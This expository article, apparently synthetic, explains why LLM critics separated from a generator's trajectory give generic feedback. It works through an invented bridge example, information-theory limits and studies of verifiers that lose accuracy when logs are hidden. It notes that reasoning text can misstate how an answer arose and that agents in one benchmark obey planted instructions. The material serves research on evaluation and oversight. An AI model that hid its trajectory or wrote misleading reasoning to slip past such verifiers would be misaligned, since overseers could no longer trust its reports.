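# Information asymmetry between generator and evaluator modules: why separated LLM critics give generic feedback

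## Generators, evaluators and what passes between them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers who build systems on LLMs often split a job between two modules. The generator produces an answer, plan, report or piece of code. The evaluator judges that output, and the generator usually then revises it. The two modules may run on the same model with different instructions, or on different models. An evaluator that writes feedback is called a critic, and one that gives a verdict such as pass or fail is called a judge or verifier.

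The generator and evaluator rarely read the same text. A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time. After a web search, the generator's context contains the question, the pages it opened and its own notes, while the evaluator's may contain only the finished answer. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that one module's context contains something relevant to the judgment that the other's lacks. A generic critique is a complaint, such as "insufficient evidence", that would fit many different faulty outputs and names neither the place nor the cause of the fault. The evaluator may write such critiques because it lacks the information to be more specific. Whether this explanation holds depends a good deal on what information is missing.

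### The refinement loop

In a refinement loop, the generator answers, the evaluator criticises and the generator revises until some rule stops the cycle. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model for every step of an early version. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of feedback, which affects one episode of work, from feedback that retrains the model. The evaluator can influence the next attempt only through the text it sends back.

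Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a feature of the company's hosted agents, describes a current commercial version. The developer supplies a description of the deliverable and a rubric, a list of criteria for judging it. The generator does the work, using tools such as web search, and saves the result as a file. The platform then starts a grader (the evaluator) in a separate context. The grader scores each criterion and explains which passed and which failed, and the generator receives that explanation and begins another round. The loop ends when the output satisfies the rubric or after a set number of rounds (three by default, twenty at most). It also ends if the user interrupts or if the rubric does not apply to the deliverable, for example because it contradicts the description.

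In this invented example, a round goes badly. A user asks an agent how many years after the opening of the Harwick Bridge its chief engineer died. A page about the bridge gives the opening year, 1931, and names the engineer, Anna Lindqvist. A separate biography says she died in 1958, so the right answer is 27 years. The agent finds the bridge page, searches for "Anna Lindqvist engineer" and gets two results. It opens the second, which is about a mining engineer of the same name who died in 1949. It subtracts and reports "18 years", and the evaluator replies, "Insufficient evidence."

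Researchers call such questions multi-hop, because what the agent must search for later depends on what it found earlier. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that retrieve documents, describes the process with a working memory *M* that initially holds the question. The agent adds to *M* each passage it retrieves and each intermediate conclusion it reaches. At the last step, *T*, it generates the answer *y* = *G*(*M*<sub>T</sub>) from everything it has gathered. In the bridge case, *M*<sub>T</sub> includes the mining engineer's page and the conclusion that Lindqvist died in 1949, while *y* is two words long.

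A generator's trajectory consists of the reasoning text, actions, tool calls and tool results that led to its output. The execution record is the part of the trajectory that logs actions and observations, without the reasoning text. The bridge agent made its mistake when it chose between two search results, so the mistake is in the trajectory but is not visible in the answer.

The evaluator's reply is true in a sense, since "18 years" offers no evidence. But the same reply would fit a correct answer without a citation, a subtraction error or a misread date. It also leaves unclear whether the evaluator has found a fault or is only reporting that it cannot check. In the second case the reply is an abstention, meaning that it gives no usable verdict. A generator that reads an abstention as criticism may change things that were right.

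### What an evaluator may see

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, write an evaluator's verdict as *V*(*O*(*T*)), where *T* is the trajectory, *O* is the view of it that the evaluator receives, and *V* is the evaluator. This notation makes it easy to hold the trajectory and the evaluator fixed and ask what changes with the view. The table does this informally for the bridge question. Its last three views also include the output and the task.

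| View | What it adds in the bridge case | What a competent critic could write |
|---|---|---|
| Output alone | "18 years" | That the answer cites nothing |
| Output and task | The question | That the answer has the right form but gives neither of the two dates it needs |
| Output, task and source material | The bridge page and the right biography | That the dates are 1931 and 1958, so the answer should be 27 |
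| Summary of the trajectory | "Found the opening year, looked up the engineer, subtracted" | Little more, because the procedure sounds correct |
| Execution record | Both searches, the two results, the page opened and its text | That the agent opened a page about a mining engineer and should try the other result |
| Full trajectory with reasoning text | A note that the second result "looks more detailed" | That detail is a poor reason for the choice, and that the agent should check for a mention of the bridge |

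The views can't simply be ranked from worst to best. An evaluator with the source material can supply the right answer without knowing why the generator missed it, while one with the execution record can find where the generator went wrong without knowing the right answer. For example, it can suspect a mistake when the record shows a mining engineer's biography that never mentions the bridge. The choice of source material also matters. If the developer forwards only the pages that the generator opened, an inattentive evaluator will approve the answer, because those pages give 1931 and 1949 and the subtraction is correct.

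A summary's usefulness depends on which details it keeps. One that mentioned two people named Lindqvist would make the error nearly obvious. But a generator summarizing its own work is likely to omit that detail, because it never identified the choice between them as important.

An execution record, if the software keeps it properly, logs events such as the query the agent sent and the page that came back. Reasoning text is further output from the model, and nothing in how the model works guarantees that this text matches the computation that led to the answer. The bridge agent could write that it had confirmed the engineer's identity when the record contains no such check. It could also give the amount of detail as its reason when the order of the results had tipped the choice. An evaluator should therefore treat reasoning text as a claim about how the answer came about, and compare it with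 the record where it can.

### Requirements, source material and trajectory

A developer can withhold three kinds of information from an evaluator. Requirements state what the output has to do. Source material is the documents, data or passages that the output is supposed to respect. The trajectory is the steps the generator took to produce the output. Each can be withheld separately, and the evaluator's feedback will suffer in different ways depending on which is missing.

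In *Outcomes*, a worked example in Anthropic's developer cookbook, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) ran the company's loop on a one-page brief about the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The grader saw nothing of the writer's trajectory. It started with the rubric and the brief, and used the same tools as the writer to fetch every cited page and search for every quotation. Its complaints about the first draft were specific. The passage on demand charges (a component of the chargers' electricity bills) contained no figure, and the source for a charging company's net loss was a news article, although the rubric required a regulatory filing. The writer then cited a document from the US securities regulator's site. The grader rejected that too, because it was a press release attached to a filing and not the annual or quarterly report, but passed the third version.

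An evaluator can therefore give specific feedback without seeing the generator's trajectory. However, this was a single run that the vendor chose to publish, and the rubric's criteria were exact enough for the evaluator to find each fault in the brief or its citations without knowing how the writer had made it. In the bridge case, a grader with the same tools could have found the right biography and reported that the answer should be 27, but it would have had to guess why the generator wrote 18.

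In the same run, the grader also had information that the writer lacked. The writer's instructions asked only for "named-operator economics", but the grader's rubric required an annual or quarterly report, so the writer learned of the stricter standard only by failing it. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in an experimental system that builds whole applications. Before the generator wrote any code for a piece of work, it and the evaluator exchanged files until they agreed on what "done" would mean. They set 27 criteria for the level editor of a game-making program. The evaluator then clicked through the running application and reported where it didn't meet them. Both modules therefore had the same requirements, and the evaluator could examine the product directly without reading the generator's reasoning.

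The goal command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is nearly the reverse of the charging brief. After each turn, a small, fast model receives the user's completion condition and the conversation so far, and returns a verdict of met, not yet met or impossible, with a short reason. This evaluator can read test results that the agent has brought into the conversation but, according to Anthropic, cannot run commands or open files. Given the bridge question, it could see which biography the agent had opened but could not fetch the other one.

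These designs differ in the kind of information they pass on as well as the amount, so the common description of an evaluator as "blind" or "informed" is incomplete. The terms are useful for comparing the same evaluator with and without a specific piece of information. A result about restoring source documents is weak evidence about restoring reasoning text, and an evaluator that cannot see the trajectory may know the requirements better than the generator does.

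### Why the trajectory often stays behind

The most obvious reason is length. The writer of the charging brief made 18 searches and page fetches before it finished a first draft of about 7,600 characters, and the text they returned was probably many times longer than the draft. Reasoning adds more text. OpenAI says it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), depending on the problem. A developer who forwards all of this pays for the evaluator to read it, possibly again in every round. The evaluator may not use it well either, because models often ignore relevant material in the middle of a long input, as Mishra and colleagues note.

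Sometimes the generator itself lacks the full trajectory. In large jobs, the main agent often delegates part of the work to sub-agents, which are separate instances. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends them for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results and logs. A sub-agent's intermediate tool calls and results stay in its own context, and Anthropic specifies that only its final message returns to the main agent. If the bridge agent had delegated the biography search, it would have received something like "Anna Lindqvist died in 1949". Neither it nor an evaluator reading its complete context could have discovered that there were two candidates.

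Composite tools have a similar effect within one agent. A developer may wrap several operations (search, choose a result, open the page, extract a date) into a single action, so that the log contains only one call and one returned value. Sheshanarayana and Goli call this macro abstraction and study it alongside delegation and compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long history with something shorter. In deployed agents, compaction usually produces a summary that lets the same agent continue. In their experiments, Sheshanarayana and Goli instead replaced an earlier stretch with a marker and kept the recent events, including the last tool call and its result. Doing the same to the bridge run would keep the page about the mining engineer but might remove the search results that listed the right biography beside it.

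Some developers deliberately withhold the agent's trajectory from the evaluator. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a grader that runs in its own context so that the agent's reasoning does not influence it.

For reasoning text the choice may not be the developer's at all. The large providers sell access to their models through programming interfaces, and these return at most a summary of the reasoning:

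- According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, the model's full written reasoning. On recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the reasoning field comes back empty by default. A developer can request a summary, which a different model writes. Several models may refuse a prompt that tries to draw the internal reasoning out in the answer instead.
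- OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens and includes a summary only on request. It does let developers carry reasoning from one call to the next as encrypted items, but only within a family of models. From GPT-6.2 on, the interface also drops such an item if the developer inserts or edits text ahead of it. That would seem to rule out moving the item into a separate evaluator's prompt, which opens with instructions of its own.
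- For its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, Google outputs summaries of the model's thoughts if the developer enables them. Google's *Gemini thinking* adds that a newer interface always supplies an encrypted signature of the reasoning, while the summary may be empty.

An evaluator outside these companies therefore cannot read the full reasoning of their models, however large its context. At best it gets a condensed version of that reasoning, which was already an uncertain guide to how the model reached its answer. Developers who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do not face this restriction. The restriction also does not usually extend to the execution record. When the developer's own software runs the tools and returns the results to the model, it can log every query and every page. In the bridge case, the log would show both search results and which of them the agent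 opened.

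## Why missing information pushes a critic towards general complaints

A critic that reads only "18 years" has to infer the mistake from the answer, and more than one mistake leads to that answer. The bridge agent got 18 by opening the page about the wrong Anna Lindqvist. It could also have got 18 by finding the right biography but mistaking the year she retired, say 1949, for the year she died. Two other possible mistakes are taking 1940, when the bridge reopened after repairs, as the opening year, and subtracting incorrectly. Each mistake needs a different correction, but the critic receives the same text in all four cases, so its feedback must be the same apart from random variation in wording.

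### How much a critic loses when runs look alike

*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how LLM agents recover from failures, contains a formula for this loss. Sort the failed runs into groups that look identical in the available view. A fixed rule has to treat every run in a group alike, so it can do no better than pick the response that suits most of them. Its best attainable accuracy is

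(1/*N*) Σ<sub>u</sub> max<sub>a</sub> *n*<sub>u,a</sub>

where *N* is the number of runs, *u* ranges over the groups, and *n*<sub>u,a</sub> counts the runs in group *u* for which *a* is the right response. The paper applies this to the choice of a recovery action, but the arithmetic is the same for a diagnosis. Imagine ten runs that all end in "18 years": four with the wrong biography, three with a misread date, two with the wrong opening year and one with a slip in the subtraction. No critic working from the answer alone can expect to name the cause correctly in more than four of them. If its view separates the runs, the ceiling rises to ten.

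The paper also shows that such collisions can occur in agent logs. When five log fields were masked, some runs looked identical even though their best recovery actions differed. This result doesn't show how often a model could guess the hidden fields from the rest.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives some evidence of how often failures look like successes. This benchmark of agents that handle business workflows, such as retail and insurance, compares the true state of the database after each run with three surface checks. The strictest requires the agent to finish cleanly, to have changed something with a tool, and to have received no explicit error in the last tool response. Still, 53,697 failed runs passed it, or 67% of all failures. An LLM might catch more than these crude checks do, but a critic that sees only the surface may not know there is a fault to explain.

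Missing source material causes the same problem. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages did not settle the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When given the passages, it objected that one of them listed a cost of $100–$300 per square foot. The answer would have been correct if the passages had contained no cost information, so the judge could not detect the error from the answer alone.

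Kumar and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a view is adequate only if situations that look the same in it deserve the same verdict. A critic needs a more detailed view than a judge, because situations that deserve the same verdict may need different corrections. A judge that knows the two correct dates can fail all four versions of "18 years" without telling them apart.

### The data-processing inequality

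Information theory gives the limit a general form. Let *C* be the cause of the fault, *Y* the output and *F* the critic's feedback. The mutual information *I*(*C*;*Y*) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning the output reduces uncertainty about the cause. (One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.) If the critic works from the output alone, the cause can affect the feedback only through the output, which makes a chain *C* → *Y* → *F*. The data-processing inequality then holds:

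*I*(*C*;*F*) ≤ *I*(*C*;*Y*)

The feedback cannot contain more information about the cause than the output did. A more capable critic may get closer to this limit, for example by knowing which mistakes usually lead to which answers, but cannot exceed it.

The chain is a strong assumption, because a critic may also have source material, search results or relevant knowledge of its own. With this second input, *K*, the limit becomes *I*(*C*;*Y*,*K*), which is never smaller than *I*(*C*;*Y*) and may be much larger. The inequality therefore rules out recovering the cause from an output that does not reveal it, but it does not rule out the critic learning the cause some other way. Kumar and colleagues use the inequality to explain why judges without the source do badly, but they did not estimate any of these quantities. Most of the numerical predictions from their wider theory failed, and they base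 their practical advice on the measurements instead.

The inequality also concerns the information available to a reader, and a real model may fail to use all of it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a mathematical model of multi-agent systems that separates missing information from failure to use what is available. An agent's chance of failing at each step depends on how much text its context holds. A separate term, the handoff tax, measures what the agent loses by starting from a summary instead of the full working material, after adjusting for the difference in length. The paper assumes that this tax is never negative, and it is zero when the summary keeps everything relevant. A summary can still improve performance overall if the benefit of a shorter context exceeds the handoff tax.

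The inequality limits how informative a complaint can be, but it doesn't explain why critics give vague ones. A critic that answered every output with "you opened the wrong biography" would satisfy the inequality as easily as one that always wrote "insufficient evidence", because a reply that never varies carries no information about the cause. Whether the critic guesses or stays general depends on what it could gain or lose by guessing.

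### An illustration with four causes

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the critic knows that "18 years" is wrong, perhaps because an automatic check rejected it, but cannot see the trajectory. It gives the wrong biography a probability of 0.4, the misread date 0.3, the wrong opening year 0.2 and the slip in subtraction 0.1. The uncertainty in this distribution, its entropy, is

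*H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* ≈ 1.85 bits

which is close to the 2 bits of four equally likely causes. The failed check does nothing to reduce it. As *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) points out, success or failure at a task is a single bit, and it does not locate the step at which a run broke.

Now give the critic a score. A correct specific complaint earns 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and a general one earns *g* whatever the cause. If the likeliest cause has probability *p*, naming it earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This beats the general complaint only when

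*p* > (*g* + *c*)/(1 + *c*)

With *c* = 1 and *g* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.55. At a probability of 0.4, naming the wrong biography would earn −0.2 on average, so the critic does better with a general complaint, which earns 0.1. If the critic then reads the trajectory, including the page about a mining engineer, and this raises the probability of the wrong biography to 0.9, naming it earns 0.8 on average. The specific complaint is now the better choice, although the critic's ability and incentives haven't changed.

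The result depends heavily on *c*, as the table shows for *g* = 0.1.

| Cost of a wrong specific complaint (*c*) | Threshold | Trajectory hidden (*p* = 0.4) | Trajectory visible (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Names a cause, wrong 60% of the time | Names the cause |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Names a cause, wrong 60% of the time | Names the cause |
| 1 | 0.55 | Stays general | Names the cause |
| 9 | 0.91 | Stays general | Stays general |

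Without the trajectory, the critic switches from specific diagnoses to general complaints when the penalty for a false diagnosis, *c*, reaches 0.5. Below that, it always gives "wrong biography" as the cause, and six out of ten of its diagnoses are false, so missing information leads to invented specifics instead of vagueness. A very high penalty keeps even the informed critic general. So does a generous reward for general complaints, *g*, which raises the threshold for a specific diagnosis to 0.925 when *c* = 1 and *g* = 0.85. A weak critic or a poor prompt can therefore produce generic critiques even when the critic has all the evidence.

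The scores in this calculation stand for whatever pressures an LLM's training and instructions create, which differ between systems. The LLM does not work through the calculation before it writes. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, judges without the source flagged 73–80% of the text of error-free answers as wrong, compared with 25–57% for judges that had it. The judges were asked to quote the offending text, which may have made a false complaint easier to produce than no complaint.

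The example uses a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 because even a full trajectory may not reveal the cause. *DiagEval* (2026) describes this problem for agents that test software by operating its graphical interface. When such an agent fails, either the software is defective or the agent missed a path that would have worked, and one run shows only the path it took. DiagEval restarts the agent from selected points in the failed run to gather more evidence.

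### When "insufficient evidence" is true

*Agent Step Value* (2026), an audit of how evaluation methods affect judgments of agent runs, includes the instructions given to its evaluators. They must use only the information inside a marked evidence block, and choose "not enough information" if the block merely restates the question or contains workflow metadata. An evaluator that follows these instructions and returns this verdict is right about the block, but it has not shown that the agent lacked evidence.

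The difference affects how the generator revises its answer. If the bridge agent takes "insufficient evidence" as a request for a citation and cites the page about the mining engineer, it satisfies the complaint as worded but keeps the error. The agent has the trajectory, so it could find the mistake, but the reply doesn't identify a particular step to check. Sheshanarayana and Goli sensibly score the lack of a usable verdict separately from a wrong verdict, and under some protocols the lack of a usable verdict accounts for many of the failures they observe.

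Better wording would help here even without extra information. A critic given the question could write, "The answer does not show which year of death you used or where you found it." This is as accurate as "insufficient evidence" and doesn't require seeing the trajectory either, but it would at least prompt the generator to check the biography again.

### Trading detail for correctness

That suggestion is more specific than a general complaint but doesn't name a cause. In the worked example, "the year of death is wrong" is correct if the agent opened the wrong biography or misread the right one, which together have a probability of 0.7. If a correct complaint of this kind scores 0.6 and a wrong one scores −1, the average score is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.12, slightly better than the 0.1 for a general complaint. So a critic that can't see the trajectory doesn't have to fall back on a general complaint.

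The values 0.6 and 1 come from *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which scores the individual claims in a model's answer. A specific claim that the evidence supports earns 1, a supported but coarser claim 0.6, an omitted claim 0 and an unsupported claim −1. The paper's system writes a coarser version of each claim and keeps the most detailed version that passes a support threshold tuned on separate data. On 11,705 claims from answers to 2,280 factual prompts, this raised the average score from 0.846 to 0.913. Withholding whole answers scored only 0.607, but deleting doubtful claims scored 0.902, so the coarser wording added little beyond deletion.

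*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers the simpler choice between answering and saying "I don't know". It proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for mistakes and a score of zero for not answering. This is the threshold from the worked example with *g* = 0. The paper also proves that if a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, abstaining is never the best choice. This is the invented-specifics case again. Most benchmarks score models in a similar way, and nine of the ten that the paper reviews give no credit for "I don't know".

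Other work replaces the two options with a scale of precision. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) lets an uncertain classifier fall back on a broader category, such as "dog" instead of "golden retriever". *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies a similar idea to long answers. The model writes progressively vaguer versions of each doubtful claim, and the method selects the most specific one whose confidence passes a threshold. Across five models and two benchmarks, this gave a better trade-off between risk (the share of claims that are unsupported) and coverage (the share of the original information that remains) than removing the doubtful claims.

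Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, give the most general account. They treat a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it would be true. A vaguer claim corresponds to a larger set, and abstention to the set of all worlds. To choose a level of detail, they sample many answers from a model, group those with the same meaning and write claims that cover progressively more of the groups. They then use separate test questions to pick a level that meets a stated accuracy target. By this account, "something is wrong with the answer" covers all four causes in the bridge example, and "the year of death is wrong" covers two.

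These four methods apply to answers or image labels, and none of the papers tests critics. The same reasoning should apply to critiques, which also consist of claims made under uncertainty, but the right value for a partly specific complaint is harder to set because it depends on what the generator can do with the complaint.

### Other ways to find the fault

A critic may already have the relevant facts in memory. If it recalls that Lindqvist died in 1958, it can reject "18 years" without a biography. But its memory can also mislead it. Kumar and colleagues expected that removing the question would make a judge without the supporting text do worse, but the judge did better. It flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw the answer alone, compared with 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and then mark down anything that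 differed. The prompts also differed in wording, so this remains a conjecture.

Solving the task afresh is a more thorough version of the same approach, but it can distract from the reasoning under review. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) examined models as they evaluated solutions with a correct answer and a flawed argument. They often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked the flaw or invented a justification for it. (An LLM did most of the sorting of these cases, and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100.)

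*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a system of cooperating agents, raises another objection, that a verifier that solves the whole problem again may add a second chain of errors. Apodex instead gives its verifier one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement the claim has to meet. The verifier then reports the disputed claim, the contrary evidence or failed check, and the repair. It can be this specific without the full trajectory because it receives the relevant part.

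Tools let the critic fetch missing material. *CRITIC* (2023) was an early system in which a model checked its output with external tools, then revised it using the resulting critique. Tools mainly restore source material, but that material can also reveal the cause of an error. A critic that searches for Anna Lindqvist will find two people, one of whom died in 1949, exactly 18 years after the bridge opened. From this it can infer what probably happened without seeing any of the run.

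The argument is weakest when the output includes its own justification. If a step in a written proof does not follow, the critic can find the fault in the text, and the prover's abandoned attempts do not affect whether the proof is valid. The same is often true of code. The critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) receives only a question and an answer, yet it quotes the passages it criticizes and comments on each. A bare answer such as "18 years" is at the other extreme, and a research report without its working is close to it.

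Kumar and colleagues tested this difference for source material. Before scoring, they rated 49 error categories by how much of the evidence lay outside the output. Giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by 21 percentage points in categories where all the evidence lay outside the output, but lowered it by 10 points where all the evidence was in the output. They call the relationship fragile, and part of it depends on two sets of translations into languages other than English.

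### Where the claim comes from

In *Critique-Coder* (2025), researchers trained a coding model to write critiques, then had it judge its own finished solutions from the question and the solution alone. They sampled 64 critiques of each candidate solution and chose the candidate with the most favourable verdicts. This method proved unreliable, which the paper, citing earlier studies of self-correction, attributes to the model not seeing the reasoning behind the solutions. But the researchers did not repeat the test with that reasoning included, so the model may simply have been a poor judge of code. The test also measured only the verdicts, not how specific the critiques were.

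*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the claim about generic feedback. It states that current evaluation is "decoupled from generation" and therefore produces generic explanations, but it offers this as motivation for its system and does not test it. "Decoupled" here mainly means that evaluators use fixed criteria and that their feedback does not lead directly to a revision. The paper's own critic sees the question, the answer with its written reasoning, and criteria tailored to that answer. It gets no access to a hidden trajectory, so any improvement comes from the criteria and the training.

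*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), which looks for errors made by meeting assistants, recommends a form of "information asymmetry". It hides its search strategy from the evaluator to avoid confirmation bias. The evaluator still receives the meeting transcript, the question and the answer, so it has the source material it needs to check the answer.

Two of the studies discussed above hold the evaluator fixed and vary what it sees. Sheshanarayana and Goli hide parts of the trajectory, but they score verdicts, not the wording of critiques. Kumar and colleagues include the steps that produced the output in their definition of what a judge may lack, but their experiments hide only requirements or source material. They count missed errors and false complaints, but do not rate how general the complaints are.

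## Experiments that hide evidence from the evaluator

If an evaluator does badly because it lacks information, hiding relevant information should make its verdicts worse, and restoring that information should correct them. Sheshanarayana and Goli tested both predictions in November 2026 by removing and restoring parts of agents' trajectories. A month earlier, Kumar and colleagues compared judges with and without source material or requirements.

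### Hiding parts of a trajectory

Sheshanarayana and Goli call the property they measure verification transport. A verdict "transports" if it is correct on the full log of a run and stays correct when the verifier sees less of the same run. They used finished runs from four public benchmarks and never reran an agent. The verifier's job depended on the benchmark:

- AgentProcessBench (250 runs): whether one chosen step was correct
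- ATBench (758 runs): whether the run was safe
- PlanRewardBench (441 pairs of runs): which run was better
- AgentDojo (754 runs): whether the agent did what the user asked without obeying instructions planted in the material it read

Software replaced a block of events in each log with a marker. The marker described the block as a macro action (several operations folded into one), work delegated to another agent, or compacted history. Another version of the log restored the exact events. The user's request stayed visible in every version, so the requirements were not hidden, but a removed block could include source documents that the agent had read.

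Seven models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 4 Maverick, judged every version. Of the verdicts that were correct on the full log, 31.0% failed when the block became a macro action, 30.9% under delegation and 20.3% under compaction. A verdict counts as failed if it becomes wrong or the verifier no longer gives a usable one.

The first two rates are probably so close because the treatments are nearly the same. Both remove a stretch of tool calls and results, and they differ mainly in the label on the marker. Compaction keeps the most recent events, which may explain why it did less damage. Deployed systems may also hide less from the verifier than this experiment did. The paper describes delegation as leaving the returned result visible, but its algorithm replaces the whole block with a label and an identifier. A real sub-agent would at least send back a message.

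### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

Each model served as a judge under four protocols. In the direct protocol, the judge gave its verdict in one pass. In the evidence-weighing protocol, it first decided whether the visible evidence was sufficient, and had to abstain if it was not. The third protocol let the judge request a hidden block before deciding. In the fourth, a second call audited the evidence-weighing verdict without any new evidence.

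| Protocol | Wrong verdict, macro actions | No verdict, macro actions | Usable verdicts, full log | Usable verdicts, reduced logs | Bad runs approved after hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.8% | 0.7% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 41.3% |
| Evidence-weighing | 10.6% | 24.0% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 29.4% |
| May request a block | 17.5% | 7.5% | 97.1% | 93.3% | 26.2% |
| Second audit | 9.4% | 39.9% | 94.6% | 67.3% | 24.8% |

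The first two columns give shares of the verdicts that were correct on the full log. For the bad runs that a judge correctly rejected on the full log, the last column gives the share it approved after evidence was hidden. That column covers only ATBench and AgentDojo and pools the three kinds of hiding.

When evidence was hidden, direct judges gave verdicts as often as before, but approved about two in five of the bad runs they had previously caught. In a refinement loop, this would be worse than vague criticism because the generator would not be told that anything was wrong.

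Evidence-weighing judges had a wrong-verdict rate about 5 points lower, but their abstention rate was 23 points higher. That looks like a poor trade, though the comparison is rough because the protocols start from different sets of correct verdicts. The prompt is partly responsible for the abstentions, since it requires judges to abstain when the evidence is insufficient and forbids guessing at hidden details. But the same prompt produced usable verdicts 97.0% of the time on full logs and 80.4% on reduced ones, so removing evidence made abstention more common even though the instructions stayed the same. This is the closest either study comes to showing what causes judges to reply "insufficient evidence".

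It is doubtful that abstention should count as a failure. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3.7 Flash on AgentDojo, the model lost 6.4% of its correct verdicts under macro actions as a direct judge. As an evidence-weighing judge it lost 95.2%, presumably almost all to abstention. But to approve an AgentDojo run, the verifier needs evidence that the agent did nothing unauthorized, and it can't have that when part of the log is missing, so a verifier that abstains is following its instructions. Other models applied similar instructions much less strictly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 16.1% in the same condition. Sheshanarayana and Goli warn that a lower failure rate does not necessarily mean a more reliable verifier.

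More deliberation on the same evidence made the verdicts worse. The second audit corrected 8.7% of the first-stage verdicts that were wrong or missing, but failed to preserve 28.5% of the correct ones. Judges that could request a hidden block did so in 37.4% of cases, but still lost a quarter of their correct verdicts under macro actions.

### Putting the evidence back

Restoring the exact events corrected 85.5% of the failed verdicts but made 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct wrong. For macro actions, out of 1,000 verdicts that were correct on the full log, about 310 fail when the block is removed. Restoring it corrects about 272 of them but makes about 37 of the other 690 wrong. A perfectly stable verifier would recover all 310, because the restored log contains the same events as the full one.

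Some of this recovery would have happened anyway. In a smaller experiment with two models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B) and two benchmarks, Sheshanarayana and Goli compared three ways of following up on a failed verdict:

| What the verifier received | AgentProcessBench, Gemini | AgentProcessBench, GPT-OSS | ATBench, Gemini | ATBench, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same reduced log again | 22.5% | 24.6% | 33.1% | 30.2% |
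| The order and names of the hidden actions and tools | 42.8% | 34.0% | 53.9% | 47.2% |
| The exact hidden events | 80.0% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 73.6% |

Asking again recovered between a fifth and a third of the failures, so restoration accounts for roughly 43 to 58 points. The middle row shows how much depends on detail. In the bridge example, the verifier in that row would learn that the agent searched, opened a page, searched again and opened another page. It would not see the name Anna Lindqvist or learn that two women share it.

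The same two models also judged logs in which the software had hidden about 25%, 50% or 75% of the evidence in the chosen block. On AgentProcessBench, going from 25% to 75% raised failures from 24.3% to 31.4% for Gemini and from 21.5% to 29.6% for GPT-OSS. On ATBench, failures rose from 17.7% to 21.1% for Gemini and from 16.9% to 22.9% for GPT-OSS. Hiding three times as much evidence added only 3 to 8 percentage points, and the failure rate at 50% did not always fall between the other two. Either the first few missing details cause most of the failures, or some verdicts are unstable enough to flip after any change to the log. Asking again recovered some verdicts, which suggests that instability plays some part.

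Many of the verifiers were also weak to begin with. On ATBench, direct judges mostly scored between 55% and 62% balanced accuracy on the full log, where guessing would give 50%, so some of the "correct" verdicts that later failed must have been lucky guesses.

### Faults that leave the final reply unchanged

A support agent that refunds the right amount without checking the customer's eligibility sends the same message as one that checked. The experiment in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) is built around faults of this kind. A scripted agent handled simulated support requests without error. A program then changed one step of a run, for example by dropping the eligibility check, and replayed it. This produced 300 faulty runs of six types, each with a matching clean run, and the judges saw these together with 100 clean runs. In four of the six types, the final reply is identical to the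 one in the matching clean run.

A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching clean runs at the same rates because the text it received was identical, so its flags don't show that it detected the faults. When the same model (the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5) saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

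Mohammadi then varied the judge's view and instructions separately, and found that the judge needed to see the steps to detect these faults and detected more when told to check them. When the judge saw every step but was asked only about the reply, it flagged trajectories with these faults 69 percentage points more often than their clean twins. The difference was 100 points when it was also told to check the steps, and about zero when it was told to check them but couldn't see them.

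Seeing the steps barely helped the judge catch faults that add an invented promise to the reply, such as the cancellation of a subscription that appears nowhere in the run. The step-checking judge flagged these runs 18 percentage points more often than the clean versions, compared with 16 points for the reply-only judge. In one case, the step-checking judge checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with 92% confidence.

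The result for unchanged replies must hold for any judge that sees only the request and the reply, but it doesn't measure how often real agents make such mistakes. When Mohammadi let the 14B model act as the agent for 60 runs, an automatic checker found problems in 13. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, which affects the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these runs, and the step-checking judge flagged 6. The reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker passed, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. The sample is small, but it suggests that seeing the trajectory helps most with mistakes that don't affect the reply.

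### Removing only the reasoning text

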